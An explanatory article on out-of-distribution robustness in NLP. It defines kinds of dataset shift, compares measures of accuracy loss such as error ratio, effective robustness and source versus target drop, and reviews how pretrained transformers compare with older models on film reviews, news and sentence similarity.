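# Do larger and instruction-tuned language models lose less accuracy on unfamiliar text?

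## What it means for text to be out of distribution

Language models usually make more mistakes on text that differs from the text they learned a task on. Researchers call the unfamiliar text *out of distribution* (OOD) and text from the original source *in distribution* (ID). They call a model robust when its score changes little between the two.

Film reviews are a standard example. The SST-2 dataset contains short reviews by experts, and the IMDb dataset contains full-length reviews by amateurs. The task for both is to decide whether a review is positive or negative, but the writers, length and style differ. Hendrycks, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Pretrained Transformers Improve Out-of-Distribution Robustness*, trained a range of classifiers on SST-2 and tested them on both datasets. One of them, a neural network of a kind common in the 2010s, labelled 87.5% of the SST-2 test reviews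 correctly but only 78.0% of the IMDb reviews, a drop of 9.5 percentage points.

Newer language models are larger, are trained on far more text and often follow written instructions. Whether these changes help them lose less accuracy on unfamiliar text depends largely on which text counts as familiar, and that has changed with each new way of using a language model.

### From labelled examples to prompts

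A classifier assigns one of a fixed set of labels to an input. Engineers train it on labelled examples, using an algorithm that adjusts its internal numbers, called weights, until its outputs match the labels as often as possible. The simplest kind, a bag-of-words model, ignores word order and adds up one weight for each word in a review. Trained on critics' reviews, it might give "turgid" a strong negative weight and "luminous" a strong positive one. If an amateur writes "we nearly walked out after an hour", none of the words has a strong weight, so the sum is near zero.

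This procedure does not favour clues that hold for reviews in general over clues that happen to work on the training set. The same problem occurs in natural language inference (NLI), the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. *A Survey on Out-of-Distribution Evaluation of Neural NLP Models* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2023) describes how annotators who had to write contradictions often just negated the original sentence. Models then learned to treat "no" and "never" as signs of contradiction, which works on test items from the same annotators but fails on sentences from elsewhere.

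A bag-of-words model also treats "dull" and "tedious" as unrelated. Word vectors, the best known of which are word2vec and GloVe, avoid this by representing each word as a list of numbers computed from the words around it in large amounts of unlabelled text, so words with similar uses get similar lists. An LSTM (long short-term memory network) processes these vectors one word at a time and updates a summary of the text so far, so its output depends on word order. The classifier that lost 9.5 points was an LSTM on word2vec vectors. A transformer processes the whole passage together and computes how strongly each word should influence the representation of every other word.

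A model that uses pretrained word vectors learns only those vectors from unlabelled text, whereas pretraining a transformer uses such text to train the whole network. Before any particular task, engineers train the transformer to predict missing or upcoming words across a large body of text. Predicting how "I fell asleep halfway through, it was so" continues requires some of the same regularities that a sentiment classifier needs, so the model has learned part of the task before it sees any labelled reviews. RoBERTa is a transformer pretrained on more text than the earlier BERT. In the experiment by Hendrycks and colleagues, its accuracy fell by 2.8 percentage points, from 95.6% on SST-2 to 92.8% on IMDb.

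Engineers can get a pretrained model to do a task in several ways. Fine-tuning changes the model's weights by continuing its training on labelled examples of the task. Zero-shot prompting leaves the weights unchanged. The user writes the task as text, such as a review followed by "Is this review positive or negative?", and the model continues it. Few-shot prompting, or in-context learning, puts a few solved examples before the question in the same input. Instruction tuning is fine-tuning on many tasks phrased as instructions, so that the model can also carry out tasks it had no labelled examples for.

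### What can shift

Write *x* for a text and *y* for its label. A dataset is a sample from a joint distribution *p*(*x*, *y*), which gives the probability of every combination of text and label. Moreno-Torres, Raeder and colleagues (2012), in *A unifying view on dataset shift in classification*, define dataset shift as any difference between the joint distributions in training and in testing:

*p*<sub>train</sub>(*x*, *y*) ≠ *p*<sub>test</sub>(*x*, *y*)

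*Measuring the Robustness of NLP Models to Domain Shifts* (Calderon, Porat and colleagues, 2023) applies the definition to language by treating each domain as its own joint distribution. This distribution factors as *p*(*x*) *p*(*y*|*x*) or as *p*(*y*) *p*(*x*|*y*), and domains can differ in any of these factors.

In covariate shift, only *p*(*x*) changes, so the inputs are different but any given text would still get the same label. The move from SST-2 to IMDb is close to this but not a pure case, because the two datasets were labelled differently. *Pretrained Transformers Do not Always Improve Robustness* (2022) reports that human annotators judged the SST-2 reviews, while IMDb labels follow the reviewer's own score, with 4 or less out of 10 counting as negative and 7 or more as positive. A grudging review with a score of 7 is positive under the IMDb rule, but an annotator might well label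 it negative.

A change in *p*(*y*) alters how common each label is. *Machine Learning Q and AI* gives the example of a spam filter that learns from equal amounts of spam and ordinary email, then filters an inbox where 10% of messages are spam. Suppose a certain phrase occurs in 40% of spam and 10% of ordinary email in both settings. In the training data, a message containing the phrase is spam with probability 0.20 / (0.20 + 0.05), or 80%. In the inbox, the probability is 0.04 / (0.04 + 0.09), or about 31%. A filter that learned to label messages with the phrase as spam would now be wrong about most of them, even though spam itself has not changed.

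The same words can also call for a different label in a new domain. Turney (2002), in *Thumbs Up or Thumbs Down?*, pointed out that "unpredictable" is a complaint about a car's steering but can be praise for a film's plot. A later paper, *Measuring Praise and Criticism*, concludes that a classifier trained on film reviews will probably do badly on car reviews. Hupkes, Giulianelli and colleagues (2022), in *State-of-the-art generalisation research in NLP*, give the example "it doesn't run", which is bad in a review of software and good in a review of mascara. They also suggest adding the domain to the input ("mascara review: it doesn't run"), so that the two texts differ and their labels no longer conflict. Prompts do something similar when they spell out the task.

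Researchers name these shifts inconsistently. Hupkes and colleagues use "label shift" for a change in what labels mean. The thesis *Learning Neural Models for Natural Language Processing* (2021) calls that "concept shift" and uses "label shift" for a change in label frequencies. Tamang, Bouadjenek and colleagues (2025), in *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data*, prefer "semantic shift", which they also use for the arrival of entirely new classes, as when a classifier for dogs and cats receives a picture of a fox.

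None of the definitions involves accuracy. Distribution shift is a difference between two bodies of text, and it does not always lower a model's accuracy. When Hendrycks and colleagues trained BERT on natural language inference examples from telephone conversations, it scored 81.4% on other telephone examples and 82.3% on examples from letters.

### Four tests under one name

Papers use the term "out of distribution" (OOD) for at least four different tests. All of them differ from adversarial editing, in which an attacker takes a text that a particular model classifies correctly and searches for a small edit that changes the model's output but would not mislead a human reader. Swapping two letters ("plcae" for "place") can be enough. Li and colleagues explain that the attacker needs some access to the model, even if only to its answers, and that the usual measure is the share of attacks that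 succeed.

The most common test uses text from a new domain, and it accounted for more than 30% of the studies that Hupkes and colleagues reviewed. "Domain" has no agreed definition, but researchers use it for bodies of text that differ in topic, genre, style or medium, such as reviews of books and of kitchen appliances, or natural language inference items from fiction and from government documents. Researchers take existing text written for other purposes, without altering it or using a model to choose it.

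A challenge set is closer to an attack, since someone designed it to be hard. HANS, a challenge set for NLI, consists of sentence pairs generated from templates. In many pairs, the sentences share their words but one doesn't follow from the other, such as "The judge thanked the lawyer" and "The lawyer thanked the judge". These pairs target a shortcut common to many models, which is to treat overlapping words as a sign that one sentence follows from the other. HANS still differs from an adversarial attack because rearranging the words changes the right answer, which an adversarial edit has to preserve. The distinction is less clear for datasets like ANLI, which was built in rounds, each meant to fool the NLI models of the time. Calderon and colleagues warn that challenge sets are useful for diagnosis but tend to exaggerate how much ordinary changes of domain hurt model performance.

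An unseen task can use the same text as a familiar one but require a different output. For example, a sentence labeled negative in sentiment analysis may be labeled positive in toxicity detection. Adversarial editing instead changes the text while keeping the correct output the same.

Text written after a model's training differs from the training text because the world and its language change. New products and names appear, and some words turn from insults into compliments. Nobody selects this text for its difficulty or to target a model's weaknesses. It is also useful to experimenters because it cannot have been in the training corpus.

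Results on one of these tests are a poor guide to results on another. In *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?*, Boglioni, Sgobbi and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned two families of open models, OPT and OLMo2, on 128 examples from SNLI, an NLI dataset whose sentences come from image captions. The 30-billion-parameter OPT model scored 96.1% on SNLI itself and 86.0% on MNLI, which covers other genres. It scored 49.7% on PAWS, a challenge set of sentence pairs with scrambled word order, where guessing would give 50%. PAWS was originally a test of paraphrase, so it probably also changes the task somewhat.

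They also checked whether doing well on one OOD test goes with doing well on another. At many points during fine-tuning, they scored each model on every test set, predicted each OOD score from the current ID score, and correlated the prediction errors across test sets. They made this correction because scores on any two test sets would tend to rise together as the model improved at everything. The corrected scores for the same two test sets could correlate positively in one model and negatively in another, and larger models showed no clearer pattern. The experiments covered only NLI and models of up to about 30 billion parameters, but within that range a single OOD score is weak evidence about robustness in general.

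### Out of distribution with respect to what?

Text is out of distribution (OOD) only relative to some reference data. IMDb reviews are OOD for a classifier trained on SST-2 but in distribution (ID) for one trained on IMDb. When every model learned its task from one labelled dataset, that dataset was the obvious reference. Calderon and colleagues still use it for fine-tuned models, counting test data as OOD when it comes from a different domain than the labelled training data.

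In few-shot prompting, distribution shift can be defined relative to the examples in the prompt instead of the training data. A model with SST-2 examples in its prompt then faces a shift when it classifies an IMDb review, but not when the examples also come from IMDb, even though its weights are the same. A handful of examples also adapts the model to their source much less than thousands of training steps do, so a small drop in accuracy under prompting may partly reflect this weaker adaptation.

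*Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance* (Seegmiller and Preum, 2026) defines shift for instruction-tuned models as the difference between the prompts in the instruction-tuning data and the prompts users send after release. The study divided WildChat, a collection of a million real queries to OpenAI models from April 2023 to May 2024, by time, type of user and region. A model might be tuned on prompts from the first few months and then answer prompts from a later month, or be tuned on prompts from Tokyo and answer prompts from California. Unlike most work of this kind, the study measured how far apart the prompts were. It used MAUVE, a similarity score for two collections of text on which values near 0 mean a large difference. Prompts differed far more between regions, where the average score was 0.05, than between periods a few months apart, where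 it was 0.54.

A zero-shot prompt to a model without instruction tuning contains no examples, and no labelled data has touched the weights. The only thing left to differ from is the pretraining corpus. *How Does the Pretraining Distribution Shape In-Context Learning?* (2025) works this case out in theory, treating pretraining as a series of tasks drawn from a distribution π and testing as tasks drawn from another distribution, ρ. The expected error then obeys

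error under ρ ≤ max(ρ/π) × error under π

where max(ρ/π) is the largest factor by which any task is more common in testing than in pretraining. The reason is simple: the error is an average over tasks, and changing from π to ρ multiplies no task's share of that average by more than this factor. If the worst case is a type of task with a density of 0.001 in pretraining and 0.1 in testing, the error can grow at most a hundredfold. If a task never occurred in pretraining, the factor is infinite and the formula guarantees nothing. Pretraining that spreads more probability over unusual tasks keeps the factor down, at the price of a higher error on the usual ones.

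The formula requires π, which nobody can write down for a model pretrained on a large part of the web. Hupkes and colleagues found many papers that claim to test generalisation without checking how the test data relates to the training data, which they call "assumed shift". The share of papers doing this had grown over the preceding years, mostly in experiments that run a pretrained model directly on test data. They attribute the growth to ever larger training corpora that are often not public. Even for OLMo2, whose training data is public, Boglioni and colleagues could not establish whether that data contained their test sets.

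One solution is to use a small model whose training data is known. *At the Edge of Understanding* (2026) uses a character-level model trained from scratch on TinyStories, a corpus of simple stories that GPT-4 wrote and that should contain no spelling mistakes. It then adds a single typo to each of a chosen percentage of words. Typos are almost certainly OOD for that model, and the percentage sets the size of the shift. The drawback is that the behaviour of such a small model may not carry over to one trained on much of the web, typos included.

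The theory text *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out that broad pretraining leaves large models with fewer truly unfamiliar domains, which helps users. But it can also make a model look robust because the benchmark resembles its pretraining data. Such a model may label IMDb reviews almost as well as SST-2 reviews and still fail when the prompt format, the goal or the rule for scoring an answer changes.

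## Ways to measure the gap, and why they disagree

Once researchers have settled what the test text is OOD from, each model has an ID score and an OOD score. The common ways of calculating the loss from these scores can rank the same models in opposite orders. In the film-review test by Hendrycks and colleagues, RoBERTa's accuracy fell by fewer points than a bag-of-words model's, but its number of mistakes grew by a larger factor. Whether better models "lose less" depends on whether one cares about the drop in accuracy or the relative growth in mistakes.

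### Drops and error ratios

Write *a* for a model's ID accuracy and *b* for its OOD accuracy, both as fractions between 0 and 1. The simplest measure is the absolute drop:

absolute drop = *a* − *b*

A drop of 0.05, or 5 percentage points, means five more wrong answers per hundred questions. The weakness of measuring the gap this way is that the same drop can be a large or small relative increase in mistakes. A model that falls from 99% to 94% makes six times as many mistakes, while one that falls from 60% to 55% makes only an eighth more.

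The relative drop divides by the starting score:

relative drop = (*a* − *b*) / *a*

The relative drop is the share of its correct answers that a model loses on unfamiliar text. It is useful for comparing models that start from very different accuracies, provided that guessing would score close to zero. In a task with two equally common labels, guessing scores 50%, so a model that falls from 60% to 50% has a relative drop of only 17% even though it now does no better than guessing.

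The error ratio compares mistakes instead of correct answers:

error ratio = (1 − *b*) / (1 − *a*)

A ratio of 1.5 means three mistakes on the new text for every two on the old. Fried, Kitaev and Klein (2019), in *Cross-Domain Generalization of Neural Constituency Parsers*, used a version of this ratio for parsers, programs that work out the grammatical structure of a sentence. They trained several parsers on Wall Street Journal articles and scored them on F1, which penalises both missed and invented phrases. An older parser scored 90.1 on the Journal and 84.6 on the Brown corpus of general American English, while a newer neural parser scored 93.3 and 88.0. The two lost almost the same number of points, 5.4 and 5.2, but the older parser's errors rose by 55% and the newer one's by 78%. Fried and colleagues concluded that progress on newspaper text had partly worsened generalisation. Only the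 error ratio supports that conclusion, since the newer parser scored higher on every corpus and lost slightly fewer points on each unfamiliar one.

They then added BERT to the newer parser. Its absolute drop from the Journal to a corpus of web text shrank from about 11 points to about 7, but its error ratio barely moved, from 2.64 to 2.59, because BERT had removed a little over a third of the errors on both corpora. The smaller drop suggests that BERT made the parser much more robust, while the nearly unchanged error ratio suggests that it made the parser more accurate but no more robust.

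The error ratio also becomes unstable when ID errors are rare. On a test of 500 items, a model with 99% accuracy makes five mistakes. If it makes ten on an OOD test of the same size, the ratio is 2, but two more chance mistakes on the ID test would lower it to about 1.4.

### The logit scale

The odds of a correct answer are the number of right answers per wrong one, and the logit is the natural logarithm of the odds:

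logit(*p*) = ln( *p* / (1 − *p*) )

An accuracy of 50% has a logit of 0, 80% has 1.39, 95% has 2.94 and 99% has 4.60. The scale stretches the region near 100%, where each further point is hard to win, and the region near 0% in the same way. The corresponding measure of the gap is

difference in logits = logit(*a*) − logit(*b*)

The difference in log-odds treats right and wrong answers alike. It is close to the logarithm of the error ratio when a model is nearly always right, and close to the logarithm of *a*/*b*, which rises with the relative drop, when a model is nearly always wrong.

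Suppose three models of different quality each lose exactly 0.5 on the logit scale:

| ID accuracy | OOD accuracy | Absolute drop | Relative drop | Error ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50.0% | 37.8% | 12.2 points | 24% | 1.24 |
| 80.0% | 70.8% | 9.2 points | 11% | 1.46 |
| 95.0% | 92.0% | 3.0 points | 3% | 1.60 |

The best model has by far the smallest drop in accuracy and also the largest error ratio. No model here is especially good at handling unfamiliar text, so both patterns result from how the measures are calculated. A study of these models would conclude that better models are more robust if it reported only absolute drops, and less robust if it reported only error ratios.

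Logits are harder to picture than percentage points, and they are undefined for a score of exactly 0% or 100%. Losing 0.5 logits from a high score also may not be as easy as losing 0.5 from a low one, so this has to be checked against data.

### Effective robustness

Much of that data comes from image classifiers. In *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020) evaluated 204 models on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, and on several shifted test sets, whose photographs were gathered in other ways. They first consider two hypothetical models, one that scores 80% on the standard test and 75% on the shifted test, and another that scores 90% and 76%. The second model is more accurate on both tests, but one would expect a model that scores 90% on the standard test to score higher than 76% on the shifted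 one. To estimate how much higher, one needs to know the OOD accuracy that models with a given ID accuracy usually reach.

Taori and colleagues estimated this from 78 standard models, which had learned from ImageNet alone and without any special method for robustness. They converted the accuracies to logits and fitted a straight line through the models. Converted back, the line gives the OOD accuracy to expect:

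β(*a*) = expit( *w* · logit(*a*) + *c* )

Here *w* and *c* are the slope and intercept, and expit is the inverse of the logit. Effective robustness is what the model achieves beyond that expectation:

ρ = *b* − β(*a*)

Effective robustness is how far a model's accuracy on the new test set lies above the line that predicts it from accuracy on the original test set. A model on the line has an effective robustness of zero, however much accuracy it loses. One of the best results on ImageNetV2, a re-creation of the original ImageNet test set, was 1.1 points above the line, from a model trained on 300 million extra images.

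*Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019) offers a reason to expect a line at all. Suppose each image has a difficulty, and the difficulties in a test set follow a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ. Each model has a skill *s*, and its chance of labelling an image correctly is Φ(*s* − difficulty), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The model's accuracy over the whole test set is then Φ((*s* − μ)/*v*), with *v* = √(σ² + 1). The inverse of Φ, called the probit, is a scale shaped much like the logit, and on this scale accuracy rises in a straight line with skill. Eliminating *s* from the equations for two test sets gives

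probit(*b*) = (*v*<sub>1</sub>/*v*<sub>2</sub>) · probit(*a*) + (μ<sub>1</sub> − μ<sub>2</sub>)/*v*<sub>2</sub>

In this account, the new test set is just harder or more varied, and no model is fragile. If the two sets are equally varied, every model's accuracy falls by the same number of probits, much like the constant logit loss in the table above.

The fit to real image classifiers is close. *Accuracy on the Line* (2021) found that on two shifted test sets, a straight line explained 98% of the variation in raw accuracies and nearly all of it after a probit or logit conversion. *The Evolution of Out-of-Distribution Robustness Throughout Fine-Tuning* (2021) found that the logit fit slightly better on ImageNet, explaining 99.6% of the variation against 99.5% for the probit.

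Other comparisons produce a bent line or no line at all. ImageNet-A contains only photographs that one particular network had misclassified. Models less accurate than that network score near chance on it, while scores rise steeply among better models, so Taori and colleagues fitted two lines with a knee between them. Language datasets built to fool existing models, such as ANLI, probably produce a similar bend. *Accuracy on the Curve* (2023) found that the trend stays curved on the probit scale when the training data contains spurious correlations, which are clues that predict the label only in that data, like the negation words in NLI. *Empirical Study on Optimizer Selection for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2022) also plotted results on the probit scale and did not always get a straight line.

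Even a line that fits well is only as meaningful as the models and ID test used to fit it. If many of those models are pretrained, the line already includes their advantage, so the result no longer shows it. The choice of ID test matters when models were trained on different data. *Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data* (Shi, Carlini and colleagues, 2023) reversed a comparison by changing only that test.

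A model can also have high effective robustness but lower OOD accuracy than others. Taori and colleagues used neighbouring frames of the same video to test networks trained to resist adversarial edits. On one such test, these networks averaged 6.7 points of effective robustness, but their OOD accuracy was on average 8.5 points below that of comparable networks with ordinary training. Taori and colleagues therefore pair effective robustness with relative robustness, the change in OOD accuracy that a training method brings. Relative robustness is a different measure from the relative drop.

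### Source drop and target drop

All of the measures so far start from a score in the training domain. If the new domain is harder for every model, they count the extra difficulty as a loss, although effective robustness spreads it over all the models through the trend line. Calderon and colleagues illustrate the problem with a thought experiment. A model trained on domain A scores 90 there and 75 on both B and C, a drop of 15 points each time. Suppose that the same kind of model scores 80 on B after training on B, and 70 on C after training on C. The model trained on A is then 5 points worse on B than the model trained on B, but 5 points better on C than the model trained on C.

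They write SS for the score of a model trained and tested on the source domain, ST for the score of that model on the target domain, and TT for the score of a model trained and tested on the target domain. This gives two drops:

source drop = SS − ST

target drop = TT − ST

The difference between them is the in-domain difference, SS − TT, which is how much easier the source domain is for a model trained on its own kind of text:

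source drop = target drop + (SS − TT)

The source drop is the absolute drop under another name. Depending on the signs of the two drops, a shift falls into one of four scenarios, which Calderon and colleagues illustrate by adding shifts that start from C:

| Shift | SS | ST | TT | Source drop | Target drop | Scenario |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A to B | 90 | 75 | 80 | 15 | 5 | Classic |
| A to C | 90 | 75 | 70 | 15 | −5 | Observed |
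| C to A | 70 | 85 | 90 | −15 | 5 | Unobserved |
| C to B | 70 | 85 | 80 | −15 | −5 | No challenge |

In the unobserved scenario, a developer sees the score rise on the new domain and has no reason to suspect that training there would have raised it further. Negative target drops are surprising because training on the target domain should help. Calderon and colleagues explain them with an example from mathematics. A model trained on elementary problems may solve the few warm-up questions in a graduate set, while a model trained only on the graduate set may learn nothing because the problems are too hard. Moving from graduate to elementary problems can produce the no-challenge scenario. Small negative values can also be noise.

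If a study uses every domain both as source and as target, the in-domain differences cancel, and the average source drop equals the average target drop. The two averages differ when a study looks only at shifts towards harder text, as studies that rely on challenge sets do. In a toy example with three domains from Calderon and colleagues, both drops average 2.5 points over all six shifts. Over the three shifts towards a harder domain, the source drop averages 15 points and the target drop 1.7.

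The target drop is also the steadier of the two under a simple condition. When sources and targets come from the same pool of domains, SS and TT have the same variance, and expanding the variances of the two drops leaves

Var(source drop) − Var(target drop) = 2 [ Cov(ST, TT) − Cov(ST, SS) ]

The target drop varies less when a model's score on a new domain is more closely related to the difficulty of that domain than to the model's score on its source domain. This was true of all seven tasks that Calderon and colleagues tested.

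*WILDS* (2020), a collection of ten datasets with realistic shifts, makes the same case for measuring ID performance on the test domain. One task is to find the heads of wheat plants in photographs, with training data from Europe and test data from other continents. Heads are harder to tell apart where wheat grows more densely, so even a model trained on local photographs would make more mistakes there.

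A fair TT score needs as many labelled examples from the target domain as the source model had from the source domain, and none of the ten WILDS datasets had enough. For several of them, *WILDS* instead uses a model trained on a mixture of both domains, which may score a little lower than one trained only on the target domain and so understate the gap. For wheat, the mixed model scored 63.3 and the model trained without target data scored 49.6.

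Another weakness of the target drop is that it measures each model against its own TT, so a model that learns the target domain badly has a low TT and can show a small drop. *Marginalized Denoising Autoencoders for Domain Adaptation* (2012) avoids this by comparing every method's error on the target domain with the error of one fixed baseline, a linear classifier trained on labelled target data. It averages the ratios of these errors because a few very hard domain pairs would dominate an average of the differences.

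A model given a zero-shot prompt has no source domain, so the same model produces both ST and TT, and the target drop is zero by construction. Under these definitions, any difference between its scores on two domains counts as a difference in difficulty.

### Film reviews

The table shows the measures for three of the ten models that Hendrycks and colleagues trained on SST-2 and tested on IMDb. For effective robustness, the reference line is fitted to the seven models that do not use a pretrained transformer. Its slope is 0.67 and its intercept is 0.16 on the logit scale.

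| | Bag-of-words | BERT Base | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score on SST-2 (ID) | 80.6% | 91.9% | 95.6% |
| Score on IMDb (OOD) | 73.9% | 87.5% | 92.8% |
| Absolute drop, or source drop | 6.7 | 4.4 | 2.8 |
| Relative drop | 8.3% | 4.8% | 2.9% |
| Error ratio | 1.35 | 1.54 | 1.64 |
| Difference in logits | 0.38 | 0.48 | 0.52 |
| Effective robustness | −1.5 | +1.8 | +2.5 |
| Score on IMDb after training on IMDb | 85.9% | 91.8% | 94.3% |
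| Target drop | 12.0 | 4.3 | 1.5 |

RoBERTa ranks first on absolute drop, relative drop, effective robustness and target drop, but bag-of-words ranks first on error ratio and difference in logits.

The last two rows largely settle the matter. IMDb was easier than SST-2 for the bag-of-words model, probably because a long review gives it more words to add up. When trained on SST-2 and tested on IMDb, the model scored 6.7 points below its SST-2 accuracy, but 12.0 points below what it reached when trained on IMDb. For RoBERTa, IMDb was slightly harder than SST-2, so nearly half of its small drop came from difficulty. Even the error ratio favors RoBERTa when the comparison is with the IMDb-trained models: training on SST-2 instead of IMDb multiplied the bag-of-words model's errors by 1.85 and RoBERTa's by 1.26.

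The effective robustness figures deserve less trust. The line explains only 64% of the variation among the seven models it was fitted to, and the word2vec LSTM lies 3.3 points below it, farther than RoBERTa lies above it. RoBERTa's ID score is also well above any reference model's, so its expected OOD score is an extrapolation.

These disagreements arise because the models have different ID scores. When two models have the same ID score, the absolute drop, relative drop, error ratio, difference in logits and effective robustness must all rank them the same way, because only the OOD score differs. Hendrycks and colleagues report results for two LSTMs with nearly equal ID scores. The one using word2vec vectors scored 87.5% on SST-2 and 78.0% on IMDb, while the one using GloVe vectors scored 87.4% and 82.1%. The GloVe model lost less by all of these measures, and its target drop was also smaller.

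### News articles

Another test by Hendrycks and colleagues shows how much of a drop in accuracy between sources can come from the test set. They trained each model on CNN articles and tested it on Daily Mail articles, then did the reverse. The models answered questions about the articles, and the score is the percentage of answers that exactly match the correct one.

Document QA, an older model built on GloVe vectors, scored 39.0 on CNN and 29.7 on the Daily Mail after training on CNN, a source drop of 9.3 points. BERT Large went from 67.2 to 59.8, a source drop of 7.4. More than four fifths of each source drop came from the Daily Mail being harder, since even after training on the Daily Mail, Document QA scored only 30.8 on it and BERT Large only 61.2. The target drops are therefore 1.1 and 1.4 points, too close to rank the models, whereas the source drops suggest that both generalise badly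 and BERT Large somewhat less so. Hendrycks and colleagues remark that the scores follow the test set. Document QA trained on the Daily Mail improved from 30.8 there to 36.9 on CNN.

However, how hard a text is also depends on the model. RoBERTa scored 71.5 on CNN and 72.2 on the Daily Mail after training on CNN, and 73.0 on the Daily Mail after training there, which makes it a case of the unobserved scenario. Its source drop is 8.1 points better than BERT Large's, but its target drop is only 0.6 points better. Most of the improvement in source drop came from the Daily Mail no longer being harder than CNN. This helps anyone who uses the model on Daily Mail articles, but it is little evidence of how much the model depends on having trained on them.

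### Ceilings and floors

A model with a low score has few points to lose, so its absolute drop can be small even when it loses most of its skill. Hendrycks and colleagues also trained models to rate how similar two sentences are in meaning, using news headlines for training and sentence pairs from a different news dataset for testing. The score is the correlation with human ratings, multiplied by 100, so zero means no skill. The bag-of-words model fell from 26.8 to 10.1 and RoBERTa from 91.3 to 75.5. These drops are nearly the same in points (16.7 and 15.8), but the bag-of-words model lost 62% of its score and RoBERTa 17%. An LSTM using word2vec vectors fell from 66.2 to −1.9, four times the bag-of-words model's drop, mainly because it started with a higher score. The relative drop is the better measure here. The error ratio and the logit do not apply, because a correlation has no error rate.

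Accuracy floors also limit the error ratio, and the limit is lowest for weak models. The bag-of-words classifier made mistakes on 19.4% of SST-2 reviews. If it had only been guessing on IMDb, its error ratio would have been about 2.6. RoBERTa, which made mistakes on 4.4% of SST-2 reviews, would have had a ratio of 11.4. A weak model can therefore have a modest error ratio even when its accuracy has fallen to chance.

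Wrong labels in the test data keep even a perfect model's measured accuracy below 100%. Suppose that 3% of the labels are wrong and a model's true error rate doubles from 1% to 2%. Its measured error rate will rise from about 4% to about 5%, so the error ratio will be 1.25 instead of 2, but the absolute drop will still be about one point. If the OOD set has more wrong labels than the ID set, the extra wrong labels will look like a drop in accuracy on every measure that starts from the ID score.

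The ceiling also limits effective robustness. If the trend line predicts 98% on the new test, no model can be more than 2 points above it. The target drop must be small when even a model trained on the target domain scores near chance, and also when the task is so easy that training on any domain is enough.

### Matching the measure to the question

Someone choosing a model for a known new domain only needs to compare the models' accuracy on that domain, not the gap. For example, BERT Base trained on SST-2 labelled 87.5% of the IMDb reviews correctly, compared with 85.9% for a bag-of-words model trained on IMDb itself.

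The source drop is the right figure for a buyer who has only a benchmark score and wants to know how far to discount it. It should include the effect of harder text, because the model will face such text in use. A team that corrects a model's mistakes by hand may care more about the error ratio. Out of 10,000 reviews, RoBERTa would get about 440 wrong on SST-2 and 720 on IMDb, so a team staffed for the SST-2 figure would have 64% more work than planned. The bag-of-words model's mistakes would rise by more, from 1,940 to 2,610, but its team would have only 35% more work than planned.

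The target drop shows whether it is worth paying people to label examples from the new domain. Labelled IMDb reviews raised the bag-of-words model's accuracy by 12.0 points and RoBERTa's by 1.5.

A smaller absolute drop does not show that scale or pretraining adds robustness beyond higher accuracy, because more accurate models tend to have smaller drops anyway. To test for added robustness, a researcher has to compare the larger model's out-of-distribution (OOD) score with the score predicted from its in-distribution (ID) score, or with the OOD score of a smaller model that has the same ID score.

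## Pretrained transformers compared with bag-of-words and LSTM models

Later work on the robustness of language models often starts from a 2020 comparison by Hendrycks and colleagues, who concluded that pretrained transformers generalise to unfamiliar text far better than older models. The film-review and news examples above come from their study. Across all their tests, the transformers' advantage was very large on some kinds of text and absent on others.

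### Seven datasets and thirteen models

Hendrycks and colleagues used existing text without editing it. They either paired two datasets for the same task or divided one dataset by the source of its text.

| Data | Task | Basis of the shift |
|---|---|---|
| SST-2 and IMDb (two datasets) | Positive or negative film review | Short expert reviews against full-length amateur ones |
| Yelp | Positive or negative restaurant review | American, Chinese, Italian or Japanese food |
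| Amazon | Star rating, from 1 to 5 | Five kinds of clothing, plus music and films |
| STS-B | Similarity of two sentences | Two sets of captions (Images, MSRvid) and two of news (Headlines, MSRpar) |
| ReCoRD | Questions about news articles | CNN or Daily Mail |
| MNLI | Natural language inference | Telephone calls, face-to-face conversations or letters |

Eight of the thirteen models were older types. One was a bag-of-words model. Six combined word2vec or GloVe vectors by averaging them, with an LSTM, or with a convolutional network (ConvNet), which detects patterns in short runs of words. The eighth was Document QA, which was used for the news questions. The five pretrained transformers were BERT Base, BERT Large, RoBERTa, ALBERT (a more compact relative of BERT) and DistilBERT (a small model trained to imitate BERT).

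The published scores include only transformers for MNLI, only BERT Base for Amazon, and a single older model for ReCoRD. The comparison of old and new models therefore relies mainly on film reviews, restaurant reviews and sentence similarity.

### Large advantages, shared failures and ties

Pretrained transformers had their largest advantages on sentence similarity, again scored as the correlation with human ratings, multiplied by 100. The table shows six of the models on two of these shifts, along with their average change in accuracy on Yelp when the cuisine changed.

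| Model | Images to MSRvid | Headlines to MSRpar | Yelp, mean change over 12 pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bag-of-words | 39.7 to 4.4 | 26.8 to 10.1 | −2.5 |
| LSTM, word2vec | 75.7 to 38.3 | 66.2 to −1.9 | −0.8 |
| ConvNet, word2vec | 81.8 to 62.0 | 67.4 to 9.8 | −0.9 |
| BERT Base | 91.8 to 89.5 | 87.0 to 69.9 | −0.8 |
| BERT Large | 92.8 to 90.5 | 88.3 to 63.6 | −0.9 |
| RoBERTa | 94.2 to 94.3 | 91.3 to 75.5 | −0.9 |

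When trained on one set of captions and tested on the other, MSRvid, the LSTM lost half its score, while RoBERTa lost nothing. Harder text cannot be the reason, because the LSTM scored 85.9 on MSRvid when trained on it. The LSTM's target drop, meaning how much lower it scored on MSRvid when trained on the other captions instead, was 47.6 points, compared with 0.6 for RoBERTa.

The transformers also did worse when moved from headlines to MSRpar. BERT Large lost 24.7 points, and the difficulty of MSRpar doesn't fully explain the drop, since the model scored 81.6 there after training on it. The older models did far worse, and the LSTM and the ConvNet kept almost no skill. Pretraining reduced the loss here but came nowhere near preventing it.

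On Yelp, the LSTM and the ConvNet lost little accuracy on unfamiliar cuisines, and on average no more than BERT or RoBERTa did. These averages cover all twelve ways to train on one of four cuisines and test on another, so differences in difficulty cancel out. In some pairs the older models lost less. From American to Chinese restaurants, for example, the LSTM's accuracy fell by 0.8 points and RoBERTa's by 2.2. Most of the scores are multiples of 0.2, which suggests test sets of about 500 reviews, so a difference of a point or two in a single pair means little. Only the models that ignore word order lost clearly more, 2.5 points for bag-of-words and 3.9 for averaged GloVe vectors. RoBERTa was still more accurate than the LSTM on unfamiliar cuisines, averaging 92.2% against 87.8%.

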